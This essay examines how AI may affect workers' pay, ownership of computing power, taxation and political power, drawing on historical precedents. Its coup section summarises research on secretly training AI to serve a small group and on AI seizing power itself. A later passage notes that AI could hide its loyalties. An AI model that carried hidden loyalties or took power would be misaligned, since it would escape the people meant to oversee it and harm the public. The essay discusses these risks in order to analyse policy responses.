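According to Axios, an investment strategist at JPMorgan thinks workers in fields exposed to AI, such as software and graphic design, have become more desperate to keep their jobs and less inclined to demand the pay they once did. This is one person's impression, not a measurement of wages.

Students have begun to avoid computing, but their choices do not measure wages. If employers still want computing graduates in a few years and find fewer of them, programmers' pay could even rise.

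Expectations can also shrink a trade by keeping newcomers away, even before anyone in it has lost a job. After several years of this, its workforce is smaller and older.

### Who has gained

The clearest winner is Nvidia, which makes the chips and now earns tens of billions of dollars in profit each quarter. Apollo's *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026) estimates that American workers have lost $28 billion a year in income to AI, or about $4,800 for each of 5.8 million people, and calls this estimate conservative. Nvidia's profit is therefore far too large to have come mainly from lost wages. Data centre owners bought most of its chips, and they were largely paying for work they expected AI to do later.

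Firms that replace people with AI can save a great deal. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) examined businesses that had spent heavily on online freelancers and found that the most exposed businesses replaced each dollar of that spending with about three cents of spending on AI. The AI developer and its chip supplier share the three cents. The business keeps the other 97 unless competitors force it to lower its prices. These firms bought work that was unusually easy to replace, so the ratio is a poor guide to what an employer would save on permanent staff.

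In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other work tasks. Their earnings did not rise, so their employers probably got most of any value the extra work produced.

Consumers gain if firms pass on lower costs, and this should eventually show up as higher output per worker across the economy. Imas saw the first signs of this in American figures in March 2026 (*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*). But such figures don't count the benefit of free advice, such as a chatbot's sound answer to a tenant's question about a lease.

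### What workers have done about it

Hollywood's film and television writers won the best-known terms on AI after a strike of nearly five months in 2023. The Writers Guild of America's agreement, which ran until May 2026, did not ban AI, but studios could not make writers use it. Studios also had to tell writers when material they gave them was made by AI, and that material could not reduce a writer's credit. Like the New York typesetters in 1974, the writers bargained while their employers still needed them, but they won rules on how studios could use AI rather than the lifetime job guarantees the typesetters got.

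Other workers have had less to bargain with. TikTok's content moderators in Germany went on strike in July 2025 over fears that AI was replacing them, according to the think tank CFG's *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe*. A strike puts little pressure on an employer that already plans to do without the strikers, as the printers found at Wapping.

Many office workers resist AI without a union. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) describes surveys in which 13% of workers had pretended to use AI while doing the task by hand. Of those who held back from using it, 45% feared making themselves replaceable. Resisting in secret may temporarily protect knowledge that only the employee has, but it prevents the employee from asking for anything in return.

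*On AI-driven Job Apocalypses and Collective Bargaining for Information* (Vincent, 2025) proposes that workers bargain together over the records of their work, because AI developers need them to train and test their systems. This would suit specialists whose knowledge is not yet written down. It would do less for copywriters or programmers, whose past work is already online. It would fail if a few members of a profession sold their records separately.

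Most workers have not yet suffered a loss from AI that they could organise around. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and about 9% said AI had helped them get a promotion. The survey question could not identify people who were never hired. They have no former colleagues to strike with and usually don't know which employer would have hired them. This may be one reason the studies of how threatened graduates vote have found only small and conflicting effects.

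### The closest precedent so far

The evidence so far suggests that AI's effect on information workers most resembles what happened to copyists after 1470 and to routine office workers since the 1980s. In both cases, much of the decline came from employers not replacing people who retired. If Azar and colleagues are right about pay, the effect also somewhat resembles what happened to American clerks between 1890 and 1930, who lost most of their pay advantage over factory workers even as office jobs multiplied. There is little sign so far of what happened to telephone operators, who lost their jobs when a machine took over all of their work.

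Four years is a short time, and the historical precedents looked alike at first. Printing had been in use for nearly two decades before the number of new manuscripts began to fall. Several kinds of data should help distinguish between the possibilities by about 2030.

| What happens in exposed occupations | Closest precedent |
|---|---|
| Few young people enter, and experienced workers stay until they retire | Copyists after 1470 |
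| Hiring recovers, but starting pay keeps falling behind other jobs | American clerks, 1890–1930 |
| Experienced workers lose their jobs and take worse ones | Telephone operators |
| Hiring and pay both recover while AI goes on improving | German officials after 1923, whose trouble had a temporary cause |

Payroll records that included bonuses and showed which employers used AI, and for which tasks, would settle much of the dispute about pay. The most useful records would cover people who finished their education between 2023 and 2026, and track them over time. If those who missed a first job in an occupation exposed to AI have caught up by the age of 30, the shock delayed their careers. If they haven't, employers may have few experienced workers to promote, and older workers could then gain bargaining power while the occupation shrinks.

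## Which conditions of the past hold for advanced AI

In the earlier episodes, most people who lost their pay or their trade could still do work that somebody needed. Copyists could write contracts, German officials went on running the ministries, and young women who might have become telephone operators typed letters or waited tables. Advanced AI might also take over the work that displaced people would turn to next. The table compares advanced AI with three episodes on six conditions that affected how much power people lost.

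| Condition | Printing | German inflation | Office work | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that became cheap | Copying texts that many readers wanted | None; pay fell, but the work took as much labour as before | Typing, arithmetic, filing and other routine tasks, a few at a time | Nearly all cognitive tasks |
| Work people could move to | Contracts, teaching, administration, printing | Little, but most kept their posts | Other office jobs, shops, restaurants | Disputed: physical work and jobs that society reserves for people |
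| Who controlled the tool | Many printers, except where rulers limited them | No new tool; the state issued the money | Many employers, but one dominant telephone company | A few companies own most of the chips; more develop models |
| Whether rulers needed people for revenue, administration and force | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps for none of them |
| Speed | Manuscript output fell 70% in 20 years | Higher officials lost over half their real pay in six years | Clerks lost most of their pay advantage in about 35 years | Unknown; economists have modelled 5 to 20 years |
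| Whether it could be reversed | Not in practice | Salaries mostly recovered within a year; savings did not | Not in practice | Hard once models are public or institutions depend on them |

Economists mostly model artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they usually assume can also do physical work. Advanced AI need not be that capable, and people might still do work such as plumbing and nursing.

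New kinds of cognitive work might not help workers displaced by AI. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) breaks jobs down into very small tasks and treats a new job as a new combination of existing tasks. A prompt engineer, for example, decides what an AI should produce, writes an instruction, reads the result and judges it. People did all these things before AI existed, and a machine that can do each of them can do the new job as soon as it exists. Barnett likewise warns that two centuries of rising wages may be a poor guide to the future, because earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people the rest.

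The speed of automation is uncertain. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation in five years and in twenty, the range the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. On the same assumptions as for the copyists, retirement would absorb two-thirds of the job losses over twenty years but only a sixth over five. In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) think computing costs could slow the change. Ordinary processors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. However, they also report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have. More efficient chips contributed a factor of only 45, so AI could still improve quickly even if chips improve slowly.

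Replacing information workers with AI could be hard to reverse. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Governments could still restrict the chips needed to run many copies. Germany could restore its officials' pay in 1924 because most of them were still in their jobs. A government that had replaced its officials with AI and stopped training new ones would need years to rebuild a civil service.

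### When wages rise but labour's share falls

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages depend on a race between automation and investment. Automation leaves fewer tasks that need a person. Investment adds machines, which makes the remaining human work more valuable because production needs both kinds of task. In the version they simulate, output is

Y = A ÷ [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L],

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour and A is the general level of technology. This holds while Φ is below K ÷ (K + L). Above that point there are too few machines for all the tasks they could do. People then do some of those tasks too, and a worker earns only as much as a machine doing the same work.

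The next table shows the model's results for Korinek and Suh's starting values (K = 4.6, L = 1), with A held constant. Capital, output and wages are indexed to 100 at the start.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Capital | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 66% |
| 70% | 100 | 119 | 83 | 46% |
| 70% | 130 | 136 | 109 | 52% |
| 85% | 100 | 131 | 36 | 18% |
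| 85% | 300 | 313 | 143 | 30% |
| 100% | 300 | 346 | 36 | 7% |

When machines can do 85% of tasks and capital has tripled, the wage is 43% higher than at the start, but output has tripled, so labour's share of it has fallen by more than half. Without the new capital, the same automation cuts the wage by almost two-thirds. Once machines can do everything, more capital no longer raises wages, though better technology still can. Korinek and Suh expect AI that automates research to raise wages in this way.

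In one simulation where full automation takes twenty years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. When full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages also collapse in that case, but they start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

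Restrepo expects total wages to end up higher than before AGI. He imagines some workers moving to a zone without AI and producing as they used to. In an efficient economy this move could not raise total output, so the workers must already be producing at least as much outside the zone, and a competitive market pays them for it. He acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone would have to compete with AI for scarce land or energy. Barnett thinks such scarcity will eventually dominate, and guesses there is a one in three chance that within twenty years wages will fall below what a person needs to survive.

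Thompson and colleagues consider Restrepo's predicted gain to workers "much less assured". Restrepo starts from an economy with no automation, whereas today's workers already benefit from machines. He also assumes that workers receive the value of what they add to output, but Thompson and colleagues point out that the shareholders of AI companies might become powerful enough to change how income is distributed. This second objection matters most here because it means a wage forecast already assumes something about who holds power.

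Several kinds of work might stay scarce, including physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that labour keeps a fixed share of income if some essential physical task always needs people. If physical work has a weight of 30% in production, workers receive 30% of income no matter how much computing power there is, and their wages grow with output. But in this model everyone who still works does physical work, so a lawyer would have to switch to physical work to share in the gain.

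*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that growth will depend on how cheaply people can check AI's work, because unchecked AI can produce things that look useful but do damage. Experienced specialists would be in demand to do the checking. Their advantage might not last, since advanced AI could do most of the checking too. People would still have reason to distrust an AI's report on its own loyalty.

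Society could also reserve jobs such as priest, judge or lawmaker for people. Korinek and Suh call these nostalgic jobs and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even after full automation becomes possible. Unlike the other protections, this one depends on people having enough political power to keep these jobs reserved.

Workers would have little power to strike in an AGI economy. Restrepo notes that if half of today's workers stopped working, the economy would collapse, but in an AGI economy their absence would have almost no effect. Workers who earn only what it would cost to replace them might still live well, but an employer could let them go and lose almost nothing.

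### Who would own the AI

Running AI on a large scale requires specialised chips, and a few companies own most of them. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American cloud companies.

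Many developers rent their chips, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which get almost all their computing power from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that the best-resourced developers together probably used less than half, though their share was growing. Chip owners and developers therefore need each other, and a developer that can rent from several owners has better alternatives than one tied to a single supplier. Google and Meta are both chip owners and developers.

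Open-weight models spread control further. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it. Estimates of how far they are behind the best closed models depend on the test:

- Epoch AI put the average gap in general ability at four months between January and May 2026.
- For cyber skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months in October 2026. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven.
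- *How far behind are open models* found a gap of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, so the longer gap may be more realistic.

A tenant who needs to understand a lease loses little by using a model that is eight months behind, but eight months could decide a contest between an attacker and a defender, or between two companies racing to improve their AI. The gap to the most capable systems may be larger, because these comparisons leave out models that companies keep to themselves.

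People who have a model may also lack the means to run it many times. If a person with one chip and a company with a million chips use the same free model, the company has a million times as much labour. Open models give people much of what printed books gave readers, but chip owners are more like a printer with type, paper and credit. For now, competition among chip owners makes ownership much less concentrated than it was in American telephone service under AT&T. It could become more concentrated if the best AI speeds up its own improvement and the leading company stops selling access.

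### Coups without soldiers or officials

In March 1920, soldiers occupied Berlin and proclaimed the right-wing politician Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Trade unions called a general strike, many senior officials ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank would not give him money. He gave up within days. Higher officials at the time earned less than half their pre-war pay in real terms, but Kapp could not govern without them. The strike probably did more to defeat him than the officials' disobedience, but both worked because he could not replace the people who refused to cooperate.

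*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could replace the people whose cooperation a coup requires. Someone who seizes power today needs many people to fight, guard buildings, run ministries and keep the electricity on, and any of them may refuse. If AI systems and robots could do enough of this work, a leader or small group could seize power without them. A head of government could do this with AI systems that obey him personally, and staff at an AI company could do it by secretly training models to serve them. So could a few people with sole access to AI that is better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion and attacking computer systems.

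One reply is that such a leader would have to trust the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that if a group gave AI the means to seize power and could no longer use people to control it, the AI could easily take power for itself. This risk may deter a cautious plotter, but it does not make a coup safer for everyone else, and an ambitious leader may believe the AI is loyal.

Developers could also train AI to refuse illegal orders. In some ways this would protect a country better than human conscience does, because every copy would refuse and nobody could bribe or frighten them one at a time. But anyone able to retrain the system could remove that refusal from every copy at once, whereas Kapp would have had to win over thousands of officials separately. Rival companies, other branches of government and foreign states might be able to resist with AI of their own. How much protection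 that gives depends on how far ahead the plotters' AI is.

Robotics is a further limit. A coup may need few soldiers if everyone else is unarmed, but people still have to build and maintain the machines. Until robots can do that work, AI threatens the independence of civil servants sooner than that of armies.

### Taxes after wages

About three-quarters of American federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026). ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) argues that this tax base would shrink only if labour's share of income fell dramatically for many years, which it considers highly unlikely because displaced workers find other jobs. Past episodes support that expectation, but the argument assumes that AI cannot do those other jobs more cheaply than people can.

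Even if labour's share falls, governments need not become poor. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 is labour income taxed at 25% and 40 is other income taxed at 12.5%. The government collects 20, and 15 of it comes from labour. If labour's share then halves while output doubles, the government collects 32.5 at the same tax rates. But the portion from labour falls from 75% to 46%, so the government has less financial reason to spend on workers, even though it has more money to do so.

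Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, expect taxes on consumption to replace taxes on wages at first. With a 25% sales tax, someone who has 100 to spend can buy goods worth 80. This is true whether the 100 came from wages or from a fortune, so the tax also reaches owners when they spend. It does not discourage investment, whereas a tax on chips or robots would, so Korinek and Lockwood advise against taxing those until much later. (Korinek is an unpaid adviser to Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.) But they assume competitive markets. If workers bargain over pay, a tax on machines also raises wages, as in the earlier example of the clerk.

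AI systems might eventually run companies and reinvest nearly everything they earn, leaving little human spending to tax. Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's problem to deciding how much of a growing stock to harvest. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. If AI capital would otherwise grow by 10% a year, it would still grow by about 6% after the tax.

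Whether states could collect such a tax depends on their bargaining power over the owners. A company can move its profits and copy its models to another country, but its data centres have to stay near their power supply. The United States can tax or seize far more AI capital than other countries can. A country with few data centres can still tax what its residents buy, but this raises little revenue if most of them have lost their income and the owners spend their money elsewhere.

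States with many data centres probably have more power than AI companies at first, because they still have courts, police and soldiers. They could lose that advantage by relying on a company's AI for administration and defence, since the company's threat to withdraw its systems would then be far more serious than any strike. Owners and rulers might also share the gains. The English crown gave the Stationers' Company a monopoly in return for censorship, which benefited both of them more than it benefited readers.

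### The case against these analogies

The three past cases in the table above are too few to show how six conditions affect power. Even if each condition were either present or absent, there would be 64 possible combinations. Anyone explaining why one group lost more than another can therefore choose whichever condition fits. The episodes also had different causes. German officials lost pay because of money and politics, so their recovery is weak evidence of what would happen to workers whom a machine can replace.

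The famous episodes are unusual. People remember the typesetters because they stopped newspapers, and the Chinese examination candidates because the dynasty fell soon after it abolished the exams. Many other occupations changed or shrank without protest, and few historians have studied them. Bessen found that automation has seldom eliminated a whole occupation in modern America, so a collection of memorable losses makes such losses look far more common than they are.

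In every past case, rulers needed people for revenue, administration and force, so comparing the cases cannot show what happens when rulers no longer need them. This is the most serious problem with the historical evidence, and adding more cases would not solve it. Oil states come closest to an exception, but even they need some people.

The evidence within each episode is stronger than comparisons between episodes. The studies of German cities and Chinese prefectures, for example, could test whether places with larger losses behaved differently. But their findings concern narrow questions, such as whether lost careers led to revolt under a weak dynasty, and nobody can use them to calculate the probability that AI will have similar political consequences.

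A single case can still refute a claim that something always happens. Most German officials stayed at work after losing half their pay, so educated people do not always revolt over such a loss. London's printers remained under control even though copying was cheap, so cheap copying does not always free the press. Many early printers went bankrupt while book prices fell, which shows that the owners of a new machine do not always keep the gains. Poverty does not always remove the power to obstruct a ruler either, since impoverished officials were still able to obstruct Kapp.

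### What each view recommends

People who expect owners and rulers to gain usually want to spread ownership, tax AI early and limit its use in government. Those who expect power to spread want open access and competition. Those who think the outcome depends on politics put more weight on organised workers and on the choice of technology. Many people combine these proposals.

| Proposal | Historical finding that bears on it |
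|---|---|
| Broad ownership | German companies issued cheap new shares during the inflation, which shrank existing shareholders' stakes |
| Taxation of AI | New York's typesetters won lasting guarantees while publishers still had reason to make concessions; London's printers waited too long |
| Limits on AI in government and armed forces | Badly paid officials helped to defeat the 1920 coup by refusing orders |
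| Open access | Book prices fell by 25% when another printing firm set up in a city |
| Worker organisation | Unions protected existing members but not the people who would have followed them |

To broaden ownership, a public fund could buy shares in AI companies, governments could give every citizen a stake, or companies could promise in advance to share exceptional profits. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and distributing its returns. Korinek and Lockwood favour such schemes because they work as insurance, paying little if AI disappoints and a lot if it transforms the economy. The German inflation suggests that people should own shares rather than bonds or fixed payments, and that they need voting rights or legal protection against dilution. A voluntary promise to share profits is the weakest option, because the company may have little reason to keep it once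 it no longer needs public goodwill.

The typesetters' experience supports setting up taxes and public funds while workers still have leverage, but it does not show that the arrangement would last. The New York contract protected people for the rest of their careers, whereas a country would need payments that continued for generations. A constitutional rule might make those payments harder to cancel, provided courts and officials could still enforce it.

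Davidson and his co-authors want AI developers and governments to ensure that AI in official use obeys the law rather than one person, that independent experts check it for hidden loyalties, and that no small group has sole access to the strongest systems. The resistance to Kapp in 1920 also supports keeping people in posts where a refusal would matter, even if AI could do the work more cheaply. Those people would need to be able to stop an order in practice, not merely approve what a machine has already done.

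The historical evidence that open access lowers prices is clearer than the evidence that it spreads political power. Open access can also conflict with safety, since users can remove the safeguards from a published model. Epoch AI reports that an open-weight model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users. A government could reduce this conflict by giving the public cheap access to computing power and to models that run on supervised machines, but it would then control who could use them.

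Workers benefit most from organising before employers have a substitute for their labour. They could bargain for shares, rules on how employers use AI, or a slower introduction. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation can bring workers large gains, but at the expense of a growing part of the economy's potential output. Employers and customers would therefore have more and more reason to end the delay. A union that won only a delay would have to use it to obtain something its members could keep after their work was no longer needed.
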